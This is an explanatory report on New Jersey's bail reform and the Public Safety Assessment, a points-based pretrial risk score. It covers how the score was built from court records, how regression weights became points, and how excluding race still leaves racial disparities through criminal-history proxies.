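# The Public Safety Assessment in New Jersey bail decisions: how it scored defendants and why it was called transparent

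## Bail in New Jersey before and after 2017

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points score that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or face a new charge before the case ends. A private foundation, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), built it for courts anywhere in the United States to use. New Jersey adopted it statewide on January 1, 2017, when a new bail law took effect. Since then, judges in the state have consulted the score when deciding whether an arrested person goes home or waits in jail, though the decision is still the judge's. New Jersey wanted such a score because it had decided to stop sorting defendants by whether they could pay bail and needed another way to sort them.

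### Arrest and money bail

A criminal case in New Jersey begins with either a complaint-summons or a complaint-warrant. A defendant who receives a complaint-summons goes free at once and must come to court on a later date. If the charge is on a complaint-warrant, the defendant is held in jail at least until a judge has looked at the case. The first hearing is called the first appearance. A trial or guilty plea can follow months later, sometimes more than a year.

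The law presumes defendants innocent until they are convicted, which makes it hard to justify jailing them before then. In 1987 the US Supreme Court called this practice, known as pretrial detention, the "carefully limited exception" to a norm of liberty. Courts allow it because some defendants, once free, disappear, commit new crimes or threaten witnesses.

Bail traditionally let defendants go free before trial, but they stood to lose money if they didn't return to court. The Joint Committee on Criminal Justice (2014), a panel set up by the state's chief justice to study bail and trial delays, described the forms of release used in New Jersey. Some defendants had to post the full sum in cash. Others could deposit a tenth of it, pledge a house, or pay a bondsman, whose insurance company was then liable to the court for the whole amount. A judge could also release someone on their own recognizance,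 a signed promise to return with no money at stake.

Judges could not refuse to set bail except in capital cases. The state constitution made all other defendants "bailable by sufficient sureties" before conviction, and in *State v. Johnson* (1972) the New Jersey Supreme Court read this as requiring judges to set bail. After the state abolished the death penalty in 2007, the exception no longer applied to anyone.

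The *Johnson* court also listed factors a judge should weigh in setting the amount of bail, including the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's criminal record, family ties, work and length of residence. Each factor had to bear on whether the defendant would return to court. By the Joint Committee on Criminal Justice's reading, a judge could not raise the amount because the defendant seemed dangerous, though the Attorney General disagreed. The court did not specify how much each factor should count. The court system published a range of bail amounts for each offense as a starting point. The Committee observed that lawyers had little time and few verified facts about the defendant, so they tended to argue about where in the range bail should fall, and the charge could dominate the decision.

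The right to have bail set did not ensure that a defendant could afford it. The *Johnson* court conceded in 1972 that "inevitably bail discriminates against the poor." The state tried twice to reduce this effect. In 1984 the Legislature capped bail for minor offenses at $2,500 unless the judge found good cause to set it higher, and in 1994 new court rules directed more minor cases toward a summons. Neither change did much for people facing more serious charges.

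### The jails on October 3, 2012

*New Jersey Jail Population Analysis* (VanNostrand, 2013) made it clearer how many people were in jail because they could not afford bail. The Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns for changes in drug law, had commissioned the study from Marie VanNostrand, a researcher and consultant on pretrial release. She counted everyone in the county jails of 19 of the state's 21 counties at 4 a.m. on October 3, 2012. Of the 13,003 people there, 73.3 percent were awaiting trial or sentencing, and 71 percent were Black or Hispanic. People under indictment who were still awaiting trial had been in jail for an average of 314 days.

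Some people awaiting trial would have stayed in jail even if they had met their bail, because another case or an immigration hold kept them there. But 5,006 people, 38.5 percent of everyone in the jails, could have left by meeting their bail. VanNostrand found that 1,547 of these, 12 percent of the jail population, could have left by paying $2,500 or less.

VanNostrand's famous 12 percent figure covers people who needed to pay $2,500 or less to get out of jail, but most retellings slightly misstate it. The Joint Committee on Criminal Justice wrote of people who could not post "a bail of $2,500 or less," and Arnold Ventures used much the same words in its history of the reform. Many defendants could deposit a tenth of their bail or pay a bondsman about that much, so a person with bail of $25,000 could be among the 1,547. VanNostrand's breakdown by amount lists only 873 people with total bail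 of $5,000 or less, so the number with bail set at $2,500 or less must have been smaller.

This doesn't justify the old system, because someone who cannot find $2,500 is in jail for lack of $2,500, whatever full sum the court recorded. But it does affect how we describe the people in jail. The Drug Policy Alliance (2013) announced the study by saying that the jails were packed with people who could not afford "often nominal" bail, which overstates the findings. Nearly half of the 5,006 had total bail above $50,000. Among all pretrial inmates, 39 percent faced a violent charge as their most serious, and almost 6 percent were there for murder. A single-day count also catches more of the people who stay for months than of those who leave after a night, so it is weak evidence of how the typical arrest ended.

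Joseph Krakora, the state's public defender, described to Arnold Ventures how detention affected a 19-year-old who could not pay bail. Police caught him and a friend with stolen electronic equipment, and a judge set bail at $2,000. He could not raise that or the lower amount that followed. He missed his classes and lost his job. He insisted that he had not known the equipment was stolen, and he turned down an offer of probation because he did not want a record. He was released after nearly six months, when his friend admitted to the theft. Defendants in that position can often go home the same day if they plead guilty, which gives even innocent people a reason to do so.

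The Committee cited supporting evidence from a study of more than 60,000 Kentucky defendants, in which those jailed for the whole pretrial period were over four times as likely to be sentenced to jail as those released at some point. In related research, low-risk defendants held for two or three days were almost 40 percent more likely to commit new crimes before trial than similar defendants held for a day at most. However, judges do not choose at random whom to detain, and the people they detain may differ from those they release in ways that court records do not show. The research also came from the Arnold foundation, which was developing the PSA at the time.

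### Dangerous defendants who could pay

Prosecutors and police complained instead that, because the constitution guaranteed bail to everyone, a defendant with enough money could buy release no matter how dangerous he was. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner raised both problems when he presented the Committee's report in March 2014. He said that poor defendants who posed little threat could languish in jail while affluent ones posted bail and left, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Should Dangerous Defendants Be Denied Bail?*

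Judges could attach other conditions to release, such as an order to stay away from the victim. But the state had never paid for anyone to check whether defendants obeyed, and there was no set procedure for dealing with those who did not. Unofficially, a judge who thought a defendant was dangerous could instead set bail so high that nobody was likely to pay it, and give the risk of flight as the reason. The Joint Committee on Criminal Justice wrote that this sometimes happened. On the day of the jail count, 546 people were being held only on bail that totaled more than $300,000 each, though the count does not show how often the bail was meant to keep them in jail. The practice was unreliable, since a rich defendant could still pay, and hard to review, because the judge never had to make or defend a finding of danger.

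In 1966 Congress told judges in Washington, D.C., to rely less on money bail and barred them from considering whether a defendant was dangerous. Of the defendants indicted there for robbery and released over the following year, 35 percent were indicted again for a later felony. Congress blamed the law for the city's rise in crime in those years, although New Jersey's Joint Committee on Criminal Justice acknowledged that the causes remain in dispute. In 1970 Congress passed the country's first statute allowing preventive detention, which is jail without bail on grounds of danger. New Jersey's reformers concluded that release for the poor and detention for the dangerous had to be introduced together, and the Committee asked lawmakers to treat its bail proposals as one package.

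### The Criminal Justice Reform Act

The Committee had been working since June 2013. Its members included judges, prosecutors, public defenders, private lawyers, and staff from the Legislature and the governor's office. They backed the change in the bail system unanimously, but for different reasons. Krakora told Arnold Ventures that his side wanted people on low-level charges out of jail, while law enforcement wanted the power to hold high-risk defendants without bail. The plan combined the two. The bail bond industry, which stood to lose its business, campaigned hard against it. The Democratic-controlled Legislature passed the plan in 2014, the Republican governor, Chris Christie, signed it, and voters approved a constitutional amendment that ended the guarantee of bail.

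The statute, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning court administration* (2014), goes by the name Criminal Justice Reform Act. A defendant with a summons still goes free at once. A defendant with a warrant goes to jail for up to 48 hours, while a new Pretrial Services Program prepares a risk assessment and the judge decides what to do. The judge then works through a series of options, starting from the mildest:

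- Release on the defendant's own recognizance, or on a bond that requires no money up front, if that gives reasonable assurance that the defendant will come to court, endanger nobody and not obstruct the case.
- Release on conditions that do not involve money, such as regular reporting, a curfew or electronic monitoring at home. These must be the least restrictive conditions that will do the job.
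- Money bail, alone or together with other conditions, only if nothing milder will bring the defendant back to court. A judge may not use it to protect the public or to keep someone in jail.

A judge can order detention without bail only if the prosecutor asks for it and the court holds a hearing, at which the defendant has a lawyer and can call witnesses. The judge must find "clear and convincing evidence" that no amount of bail and no set of conditions would be enough. For murder and crimes that carry a possible life sentence, the law presumes detention once the judge finds probable cause, and the defendant stays in jail unless evidence rebuts that presumption. For everyone in detention, the state has 90 days to obtain an indictment and another 180 to begin the trial, although some delays do not count and a judge can grant extensions.

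Money bail therefore remains in the text of the law, and the Committee had said that it was not proposing abolition. But bail became a last resort for a single purpose. The supervision that the old system lacked now had staff and a budget, with $22 million a year set aside from court fees.

### Why the law called for a risk assessment instrument

Under these rules, a judge has two days to decide how likely a defendant is to flee or do harm. The Act requires the judge to consider a risk assessment first, which the program's staff must prepare using a risk assessment instrument.

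A pretrial risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that uses recorded facts about a defendant to estimate their chance of failure, meaning missing court or picking up a new charge. To build one, researchers collect the records of many past defendants who were released and look for facts that were more common among those who failed. Each such fact becomes a risk factor and earns points according to how strongly it is associated with failure. Someone then adds up the points for a new defendant. If 20 of every 100 past defendants with the same total missed a court date, the new defendant's estimated chance of missing one is 20 percent. This estimate describes the group, and nobody can tell from it whether this defendant will be among the 20.

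The idea was about fifty years old by then. Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues, in *Evidence Over Imitation*, trace it to the early 1960s, when the Vera Institute, a New York nonprofit, tried to build a points scale to predict whether a defendant would show up to court. In 1968 the American Bar Association thought the methods for predicting crime were too weak to justify preventive detention, and the *Johnson* court relied on the association's standards four years later. By 2014 the Committee believed that research had made those methods strong enough. It also thought these instruments would fix the problem with the old list of bail factors, because points set in advance how much each fact counts.

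The Committee was more confident than some of its evidence justified. It pointed to New Jersey's juvenile courts, which had adopted a risk instrument, and to Essex County, where the average number of young people in detention fell from about 244 in 2003 to 71 in 2012. But the number had already fallen to 115 by 2006, and the state Supreme Court approved the instrument only in 2009. The county had also begun to use alternatives such as home detention, which probably explain much of the drop. For adults, the Committee relied heavily on one expert, VanNostrand, who had carried out the jail study, written the reports on Virginia's instrument that the Committee cited repeatedly, and worked on the Arnold foundation's research. She also appeared before the Committee in person. This doesn't make her findings wrong, but they were not evidence from several independent sources.

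The Act did not name a tool. It required one that was "objective, standardized, and developed based on analysis of empirical data" and approved by the state's top court administrator, and it barred release recommendations from discriminating by race, ethnicity, gender or socio-economic status. The courts chose the PSA, which scores nine risk factors. Bechtel and colleagues list Kentucky, Arizona and Utah as the other states that have adopted it statewide. Advancing Pretrial's *Tremendous Positive Change* describes how New Jersey police also use the PSA when they choose between a summons and a warrant.

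The judge may disagree with the assessment. A judge who releases someone on terms that go against its recommendation must explain why in the release order, and any detention order must give written reasons. The judge also hears information that the Committee did not expect an instrument to cover, including the circumstances of the alleged crime and the strength of the evidence.

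## How the score was built from court records

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation began research for the PSA in 2011 and finished the score in 2013. When it announced the score, it said that fewer than 10 percent of courts then used a data-driven assessment of a defendant's danger to the community (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, 2013).

Researchers had built most existing risk assessment tools from a single county's records, so nobody could be sure they would work elsewhere. Even the tools built on wider data combined the risks of missing court and of a new arrest into one total, according to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, a short account of the PSA's sources. A judge who sees only the total can't tell a forgetful defendant, who may just need a reminder, from one who is likely to commit another burglary. The foundation wanted separate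 scores for the two risks, and a warning for violence.

Many tools also depended on an interview. In 2009, Lowenkamp and Whetzel described one for the federal courts in *The Development of an Actuarial Risk Assessment Instrument for U.S. Pretrial Services*. It gave points for lacking a college degree, being unemployed, not owning a home and having a drug problem. Federal officers gathered this information by interviewing the defendant and checking the answers, and they had to give the court a typed report within hours. A busy county court without that staff could not interview everyone who came through its jail and check their answers.

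### The Kentucky test

Christopher Lowenkamp, who had helped design the federal tool, and Marie VanNostrand, who had counted New Jersey's jail inmates, tested whether defendants could be scored without an interview. Kentucky's courts already scored defendants on 12 factors, three of which came from interviews. In *Assessing Pretrial Risk Without a Defendant Interview* (2013), VanNostrand and Lowenkamp used the records of more than 190,000 Kentucky defendants to compare this tool with a version without those three factors. They concluded that the shorter version was just as predictive.

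That conclusion rested on a comparison between two scores with nine factors in common. Such scores rank most defendants similarly, so the shorter one could easily match the longer one. The test is good evidence that Kentucky could drop its three questions and lose little, but weaker evidence against interviews in general, because other questions might have been more useful and defendants in other states may differ from Kentucky's. The foundation needed to test this again with national data.

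### Nine datasets and 1.5 million cases

For the national score, the researchers looked for data that covered several jurisdictions and had already been used to build or check a pretrial tool. They found nine datasets, with 1,515,051 cases in total. Seven came from Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia, and the other two came from the federal pretrial system and the District of Columbia. The cases ran from October 2001 to December 2011, according to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019) that Arnold Ventures reviewed.

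The formula document, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), called the data behind the score "the largest, most diverse set of pretrial records ever assembled." The data were not a representative sample of American courts, though they may well have been the largest and most diverse set. Kentucky and Connecticut supplied data from every county, Florida from six and Maine from three. Kentucky's 120 counties make up nearly two-thirds of the 189 counties and cities in the state datasets. Adding the 94 federal districts brings the total to 283 jurisdictions, which the foundation usually rounded up to 300 but gave as "more than 300" in its 2013 announcement.

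New Jersey's state courts contributed no cases, so the state's only cases in the data came from its federal district. The researchers chose the federal dataset because it had already been used to build the federal tool, which Lowenkamp and Whetzel had started with data on 565,178 defendants. If the same file went into the PSA, more than a third of the 1.5 million cases were federal. This is only a rough guess, because Utah Courts' account does not give the number of cases from each source.

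The researchers then kept only the 746,525 cases, about half the total, in which the defendant was released at some point before the case ended. A defendant held in jail until the case ends has no chance to skip court or commit a crime outside jail, so the records can't show what that person would have done if released. The 2016 formula document nevertheless described the PSA as based on all 1.5 million cases.

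The researchers could hardly have avoided leaving out defendants who stayed in jail, but doing so left a gap in the evidence. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) call this the selective labels problem in *Triage Score*, a study that uses data from a trial of the PSA in Utah. Researchers see an outcome only for people who received a particular decision. Suppose that judges released few defendants with violent records, and chose those who had a steady job and a family at home. The data would show how these few behaved, and a score built on them could underestimate the risk from the others. Where release depended on money, the data would overrepresent people who could pay. The gap was wide in the federal file, where 59 percent of defendants stayed in jail.

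Limiting the data to released defendants also grouped people who went home on the first day, and had months in which to fail, with people who got out shortly before trial and had perhaps a week. The larger worry for New Jersey is that the old records held the least information about the kind of defendants its reform was meant to free, those whom money bail had kept in jail.

### How 960 possible factors became nine

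The nine datasets contained 960 potential risk factors. North Carolina Courts' *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a set of slides about the score, lists the kinds: demographics, the current offense, criminal history, substance use, mental health, education, employment, residence and community ties.

The researchers began with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They then used bivariate analyses to compare one factor with one outcome, for example by checking whether defendants with a pending case miss court more often than those without. Finally, they used multivariate analyses, which cover many factors at once, to find out how much each one contributes when the others stay the same. Defendants with a pending case also tend to have longer records, so comparing one factor at a time would count the same difference twice.

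Nine factors came through:

- age at the current arrest
- a violent current charge
- another charge pending at the time of the arrest
- an earlier misdemeanor conviction
- an earlier felony conviction
- an earlier violent conviction
- a missed court date in the past two years
- a missed court date before that
- an earlier sentence to incarceration

According to Utah Courts' account, when any of these nine factors was present, the rates of missed court dates and new criminal activity rose "by 5 percent or more", and the rate of new violent criminal activity nearly doubled. If 20 percent of defendants without a factor miss court, a 5 percent rise could mean that 21 percent of those with it do, or that 25 percent do. The second reading seems more likely, because a great many factors would qualify if a rise to 21 percent were enough.

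The score does not count employment, residence or drug use. According to the foundation's 2013 research summary, quoted in the Stanford factsheet, adding interview-dependent factors "did not improve the risk assessment's predictive performance" for any of the three outcomes. A fact can predict failure on its own and still add nothing to a score. In Lowenkamp and Whetzel's federal data, 9 percent of unemployed defendants missed court or had a new arrest, compared with 6 percent of those with jobs. The rate was 10 percent for defendants with a current drug problem and 5 percent for the rest. But if unemployed defendants fail more often mainly because more of them have missed court before, a question about work adds little to a score that already counts missed court dates.

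The federal tool kept those same factors after multivariate analyses, which seems to conflict with this finding. Both results could be right. The federal tool used fewer facts from the criminal record, counting felony convictions, missed court dates and pending cases but not misdemeanors, violent convictions or past incarceration, so interview answers could add more to its predictions. And with around 200,000 defendants, a factor can pass a statistical test while hardly improving the predictions. A third possibility is less favorable to the PSA. Agencies in different places probably recorded employment and drug use differently, and inconsistent records make a factor look weaker than it is. The foundation's public accounts give the conclusion without the figures behind it, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

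Some people in the field still see a use for facts outside court records. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) still uses an interview-based tool, and CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026) describes a recent update of the court appearance rates behind it. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advised considering a tool that assesses dynamic factors, which can change, such as employment or drug use. Their advice may have less to do with predicting what defendants will do than with helping them, since a court can send a defendant to drug treatment but can't change a ten-year-old conviction.

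### How a regression becomes points

After choosing the factors, researchers decide how many points to give each one. They usually start with logistic regression, a method that finds the weights that best fit the outcomes of past cases. It uses odds instead of percentages, so a 10 percent chance of failure becomes odds of 1 to 9.

Take an invented county where researchers have data on three yes-or-no facts about released defendants. $M$ is 1 if the defendant has missed court before and 0 otherwise, $C$ is 1 for an earlier conviction, and $P$ is 1 for another pending case. Suppose that the regression gives this equation for $p$, the chance of missing court:

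$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.20 + 1.10M + 0.69C + 0.34P$$

The number in front of each fact is its coefficient. Raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio, the number by which that fact multiplies the odds.

| Fact | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court before | 1.10 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Earlier conviction | 0.69 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Another pending case | 0.34 | 1.4 | 1 |

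A defendant with none of the three facts has odds of missing court of 1 to 9, or a 10 percent chance. Having missed court before triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance. A defendant with all three facts has about a 48 percent chance.

Logarithms are impractical to use in a courthouse. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on medical scores, describes the classical solution, which is to scale the coefficients and round them to whole numbers. Dividing the three coefficients by the smallest gives roughly 3, 2 and 1. A clerk can then score a defendant by addition.

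Rounding loses some information. In the invented county, the regression put the chances at 25 percent for a defendant who has missed court before and 24 percent for one with a conviction and a pending case, but both get 3 points. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) lists this loss among the weaknesses of scores made from regressions. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) builds on newer methods that avoid rounding by having a computer search for the best whole-number weights from the start. Still, the loss from rounding is often small. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes scores for pretrial release made by picking a few factors, fitting a regression and rounding. These scores predicted as well as a sophisticated statistical model.

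The PSA's designers used a variant of this method. Lowenkamp told the Stanford group that they had based the weights on the odds ratios from logistic regression, and had rounded these "to provide easier scoring and increase generalizability." The second reason is sensible, because exact coefficients partly reflect chance patterns in the data that produced them, and rounded numbers may work better in a new place. Easier scoring matters less now, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), the organization that helps courts use the PSA, requires them to calculate scores with an automated system. The rules in APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid human error.

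In the invented county, rounding the odds ratios gives the same points as scaling the coefficients, but the two methods do not always agree. A factor that makes no difference has an odds ratio of 1, so simple rounding would still give it a point. Rounding would also give an odds ratio of 9 three times the points of an odds ratio of 3, although its coefficient is only twice as large. The designers could have limited these problems by leaving out weak factors or adjusting the results, but Lowenkamp does not discuss this in those two sentences.

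### What the foundation published about the weights

The foundation did not publish its fitting steps when it released the score. Its 2013 announcement gave the size of the dataset and the number of factors. The 2016 document made the formula public, but it explained the weights only by how strongly each factor was related to each outcome. APPR's *How the PSA Works* offers much the same explanation today. Utah Courts' account adds the order of the analyses, and Lowenkamp's 2019 remark adds the rounded odds ratios. No fuller public account appears to have followed.

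Lowenkamp and Whetzel had given more detail about the federal tool. They explained that they had built it on half of their sample and tested it on the other half, and they printed the failure rates for every factor in both halves. The documents above do not include the PSA's regression coefficients, their margins of error or the method for combining nine datasets from different agencies. Anyone can check that a defendant's points add up correctly, but an outsider would need the development records to check whether a factor worth two points should have been worth one. This report later discusses researchers who asked for those records.

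The foundation tested the finished score on more than 500,000 other cases, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The slides identify the sources of these cases only as two states and one locality each in the Northeast, Southwest and Midwest.

### What the records leave out

The PSA's designers had to work with the records that police and courts keep to process cases. The PSA counts a failure to appear when a defendant misses a pretrial hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A defendant who fled the state, one who was in the hospital and one who went to the wrong courthouse all count the same if the judge issues a warrant, and none of them counts if the judge just sets a new date. Two counties whose defendants behave identically can therefore have different failure rates if judges in one issue warrants more readily.

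New crimes pose a different problem because the records show arrests rather than crimes. An unsolved burglary doesn't appear in the defendant's file, but the arrest of an innocent person counts as a failure, as does a citation or summons. The foundation named this outcome "new criminal activity." APPR now calls it "new criminal arrest," which describes the data better and keeps the same initials.

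The same gaps affect the score's factors. A missed hearing that counted as a failure to appear in one case adds points in the next, and the reason for missing it is still left out. A defendant from a county with strict judges may therefore start with a higher score. A pending charge adds points even if the prosecutor later drops it.

Records can also be missing. In the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues had to leave out defendants with records from other states that the court's software could not read. If nobody notices such a gap, a defendant with a long record elsewhere could look like a first-time arrestee. Kristin Bechtel of Arnold Ventures told the Stanford group that courts without the necessary data would have to fix that before using the PSA.

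## Race, zip codes and other facts left out of the score

The PSA's designers dropped some facts about defendants because they did not improve the predictions, and others because using them would have been unfair or illegal. Critics mostly accept these exclusions but object that the facts the score still uses, above all the criminal record, contain much of the same information.

### What the PSA does not count

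In its 2016 formula document, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation wrote that the PSA "does not rely on factors such as race, ethnicity, or geography." California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, an infographic from the foundation, gives a longer list of excluded factors, adding gender, religion, national origin, marital and family status, schooling, work, income, home address and past drug use.

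Neither list uses the term "zip code," but "geography" and "home address" cover it. Fox Business' *Judging by algorithm*, a short explainer, uses the phrase "where a person lives." Vice's *An Algorithm Is Replacing Bail Hearings in New Jersey* mentions zip codes, but as inputs to other tools. It groups them with education and relatives' time in prison as facts that can stand in for race, and reports the foundation's view that the PSA is different.

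New Jersey Courts' *Public Safety Assessment New Jersey Risk Factor Definitions* (2018) also excludes from the score juvenile records, domestic violence restraining orders, traffic offenses, local ordinance violations and petty disorderly persons offenses. An arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal before the new offense adds no points, but an arrest does add points if the case was still open, and the defendant was on release, when the new offense allegedly took place. Open cases include those in pretrial intervention, a program that can end without a conviction. The rules also make no exception for a missed hearing in a case that later ended without a conviction.

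Some of the rules protect poor defendants. Missing a hearing about unpaid fines does not count as a failure to appear, and jail in place of a fine does not count as a sentence to incarceration. But a sentence of 14 days or more counts even if the defendant served it before the case ended. Under the old system, a defendant who could not pay bail might spend a month in jail and then plead guilty in return for a sentence of time served, which adds points today. A richer defendant who waited at home and got probation for the same offense has no such sentence on record.

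In 2021 the Legislature also barred the instrument from considering certain marijuana and hashish offenses, including possession and some kinds of dealing, whether as charges or convictions (New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument*, 2022).

A judge may still consider facts left out of the score. New Jersey Courts' list of myths about the reform included the belief that judges can no longer consider a defendant's juvenile record.

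### Why the designers left these facts out

Matt Alsdorf, the foundation's vice president of criminal justice, gave fairness as a reason. In Route Fifty's *New Jersey Courts IT Team Preps for the State’s Landmark Bail Reforms* (2016), he said that the PSA used none of the factors that most people saw as "potentially having a racially disparate impact." He named neighborhood, employment and age at first arrest. Age at first arrest partly reflects where someone grew up, because police who patrol a neighborhood heavily will arrest some teenagers there for things that go unnoticed elsewhere. The PSA uses age at the current arrest instead.

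Alsdorf told Vice that the facts most closely correlated with race also weren't very useful. This fits the foundation's finding that interview answers added nothing to the predictions, and omitting them saved courts the cost of interviews. If he was right, the designers gave up little by leaving these facts out, so the choice is weak evidence of how much accuracy they would have sacrificed for fairness. Criminal history was a harder case because it predicts well but also differs by race, and the designers kept it. Alsdorf conceded to Vice that conviction records are not race-blind, although relying on convictions lets the PSA avoid some of the problems with counting every past arrest.

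The designers had little legal choice but to leave race out of the score. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, law professor Sandra Mayson calls excluding race an "almost-universal orthodoxy" and cites a general consensus that using it would be unconstitutional.

Marie VanNostrand, who created the PSA with Christopher Lowenkamp, told Mayson in 2016 that when she builds a tool, she also looks for factors that predict equally well for different races and discards the rest. It is unclear how strictly she applied this rule to the PSA. The PSA gives a point for a misdemeanor conviction, although Mayson notes that VanNostrand and other researchers have found such convictions to be less predictive of a later serious arrest for people of color than for white people. Including them would still be consistent with the rule if they predict arrests of all kinds equally well for all races, but the foundation's published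 accounts do not include the figures that would show this.

Colorado's designers made different choices. According to Petis (2023), in *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, the state's 2012 tool, the CPAT, covered whether the defendant had a phone, owned or rented a home, helped pay for housing and had ever had mental health treatment. According to Stanford Law School, the data behind the CPAT also went into the PSA, so two sets of designers studied some of the same defendants and reached opposite conclusions about housing. Both could have been right, since owning a home may have predicted success in Colorado but not across nine datasets. Still, counting home ownership is awkward in a system meant to stop sorting defendants by wealth.

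Colorado revised its tool in 2020 and dropped the items on phones, housing and mental health treatment. But the new version kept age at first arrest and added prior arrests and employment or education, none of which the PSA counts.

New York City's designers were stricter about which parts of the criminal record they used. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, describes how researchers removed low-level marijuana offenses and "theft of service," mainly subway turnstile jumping, from their data to reduce the differences between racial groups. Designers can therefore use criminal history but leave out the offenses whose appearance in the records depends most on where police choose to look.

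### How a score can differ by race without using race

A proxy is an input that carries information about a trait that is itself left out of the score. Take an invented county with two areas, A and B. Eighty percent of the county's Black defendants live in A, as do 20 percent of its white defendants. Police rearrest 30 percent of released defendants from A and 20 percent of those from B. Suppose that a score uses only the area, so that everyone from A gets a prediction of 30 percent and everyone from B gets 20 percent. The average predictions for the two groups are:

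$$\text{Black defendants: } 0.8 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 20 = 28 \text{ percent}$$

$$\text{White defendants: } 0.2 \times 30 + 0.8 \times 20 = 22 \text{ percent}$$

The score does not use race as an input, and two neighbors of different races get the same score. The average scores of the two racial groups still differ by six points because the groups tend to live in different places.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the areas differ. If Black and white defendants from the same area have the same rearrest rate, and something about A, such as a lack of jobs, raises the rate for everyone there, then the groups' true rates are also 28 and 22 percent, and the score is accurate.

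But perhaps police rearrest 30 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants wherever they live. If the county has equal numbers of each, researchers who compare the areas will find a rearrest rate of 28 percent in A and 22 percent in B. They will conclude that area predicts rearrest, but it does so only because it is correlated with race. A white defendant from A would get a prediction of 28 percent when the true chance is 20 percent, and a Black defendant from B would get 22 percent when the true chance is 30 percent.

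In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie distinguish the direct effects of using race itself from the proxy effects of using facts correlated with race. Their example of such a fact is criminal history, which the PSA does use.

The same arithmetic applies to criminal history. Suppose that 60 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants have a prior conviction, and that police rearrest 30 percent of people with a prior conviction and 20 percent of people without one. A score based only on prior convictions would then give Black defendants an average predicted rearrest rate of 26 percent and white defendants 24 percent. The gap is smaller than before because, in this example, prior convictions are less closely correlated with race than addresses are.

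In *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (2021), Melissa Hamilton, a legal scholar and criminologist, found gaps of this kind in real PSA scores. She studied more than 200,000 defendants in Illinois and Kentucky and sorted them into low, medium and high risk of a new arrest. The table gives the shares for defendants whom judges released.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, low risk | 48% | 30% |
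| Illinois, high risk | 9% | 13% |
| Kentucky, low risk | 47% | 33% |
| Kentucky, high risk | 10% | 16% |

Judges' choices about whom to release could have produced some of these gaps, so Hamilton also looked at everyone scored in Illinois, including those who stayed in jail. The pattern was similar, with 42 percent of white defendants and 25 percent of Black defendants rated low risk. A score can therefore leave out race and still give very different results for different races. The unequal scores are not necessarily wrong, since the groups' rearrest rates may differ as much as their scores.

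Criminal history probably explains much of the difference. Hamilton reports that Lowenkamp and the psychologist Jennifer Skeem studied a risk tool for federal prisoners and found that minority prisoners tended to score higher, largely because of the criminal history items. Hamilton also cites weaker evidence, an estimate that 8 percent of American adults have a felony conviction, compared with almost a third of adult Black men. This comparison exaggerates the racial gap because the first figure includes women, who have fewer convictions than men.

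Removing criminal history from the PSA would shrink the racial gap but leave very little of the score. Seven of the nine factors come from the defendant's other cases, and the other two are age and whether the current charge is violent. Mayson argues that if police arrest Black people more often than white people, any fact that helps predict arrest will tend to be correlated with race, and designers can break that link only by making the predictions worse.

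### When ignoring race or gender causes errors

Leaving race out can even hurt Black defendants. When Mayson was a public defender in New Orleans, police there arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things," so a Black man's three past arrests suggested only that he lived in the city. Police rarely arrested white men, so a white man with the same record seemed unusually likely to get into trouble. A score that ignores race treats the two men alike, which makes the Black man look riskier than he is and the white man look safer than he is.

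The PSA avoids this case because it doesn't count past arrests, but convictions could have the same problem. Suppose that, among defendants with an old conviction for a minor offense, police rearrest 30 percent of those who are white and 24 percent of those who are Black. If the two groups are the same size, a race-blind score predicts 27 percent for everyone, which is three points too high for Black defendants and three too low for white defendants.

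A score could correct this by giving the conviction fewer points when the defendant is Black. Mayson favors this in principle because it would make the score fairer and more accurate, though she thinks it is not feasible for simple checklists. A court would also have to score two people with identical records differently because of their race, which many people would find objectionable whichever group it helped. Designers usually drop the factor instead. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, for example, rejected past arrests as an input because their predictive value differed so much by race, although excluding them made its model less accurate overall.

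Omitting gender raises the same issue. Suppose a fifth of the defendants with a certain score are women, and police rearrest 20 percent of these women and 35 percent of the men. The overall rate is 32 percent, which is close to the men's rate but far too high for the women, who may then face stricter conditions than their own records justify. Hamilton cites a study on this by Skeem and colleagues, subtitled *The Cost of Treating Women Like Men*.

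It is unclear how much leaving out gender matters for the PSA. According to the foundation's 2013 research summary, which Stanford Law School quotes, defendants in each risk category "failed at similar rates, regardless of their race or gender." Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research also describes a study in Fulton County, Georgia, that found no evidence that the PSA worsened predictive bias by race or sex. If the same is true in New Jersey, leaving out gender does women little harm. But "similar" rates could still differ by several percentage points, and because women are a minority of defendants, the overall failure rate for a score depends mostly on men.

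The PSA does use age, which nobody chooses, and gives extra points to defendants under 23. One possible defense is that everyone who lives long enough passes through both age groups, so over a lifetime the rule treats people alike, which would not be true of a rule based on gender or race.

### What New Jersey's law requires

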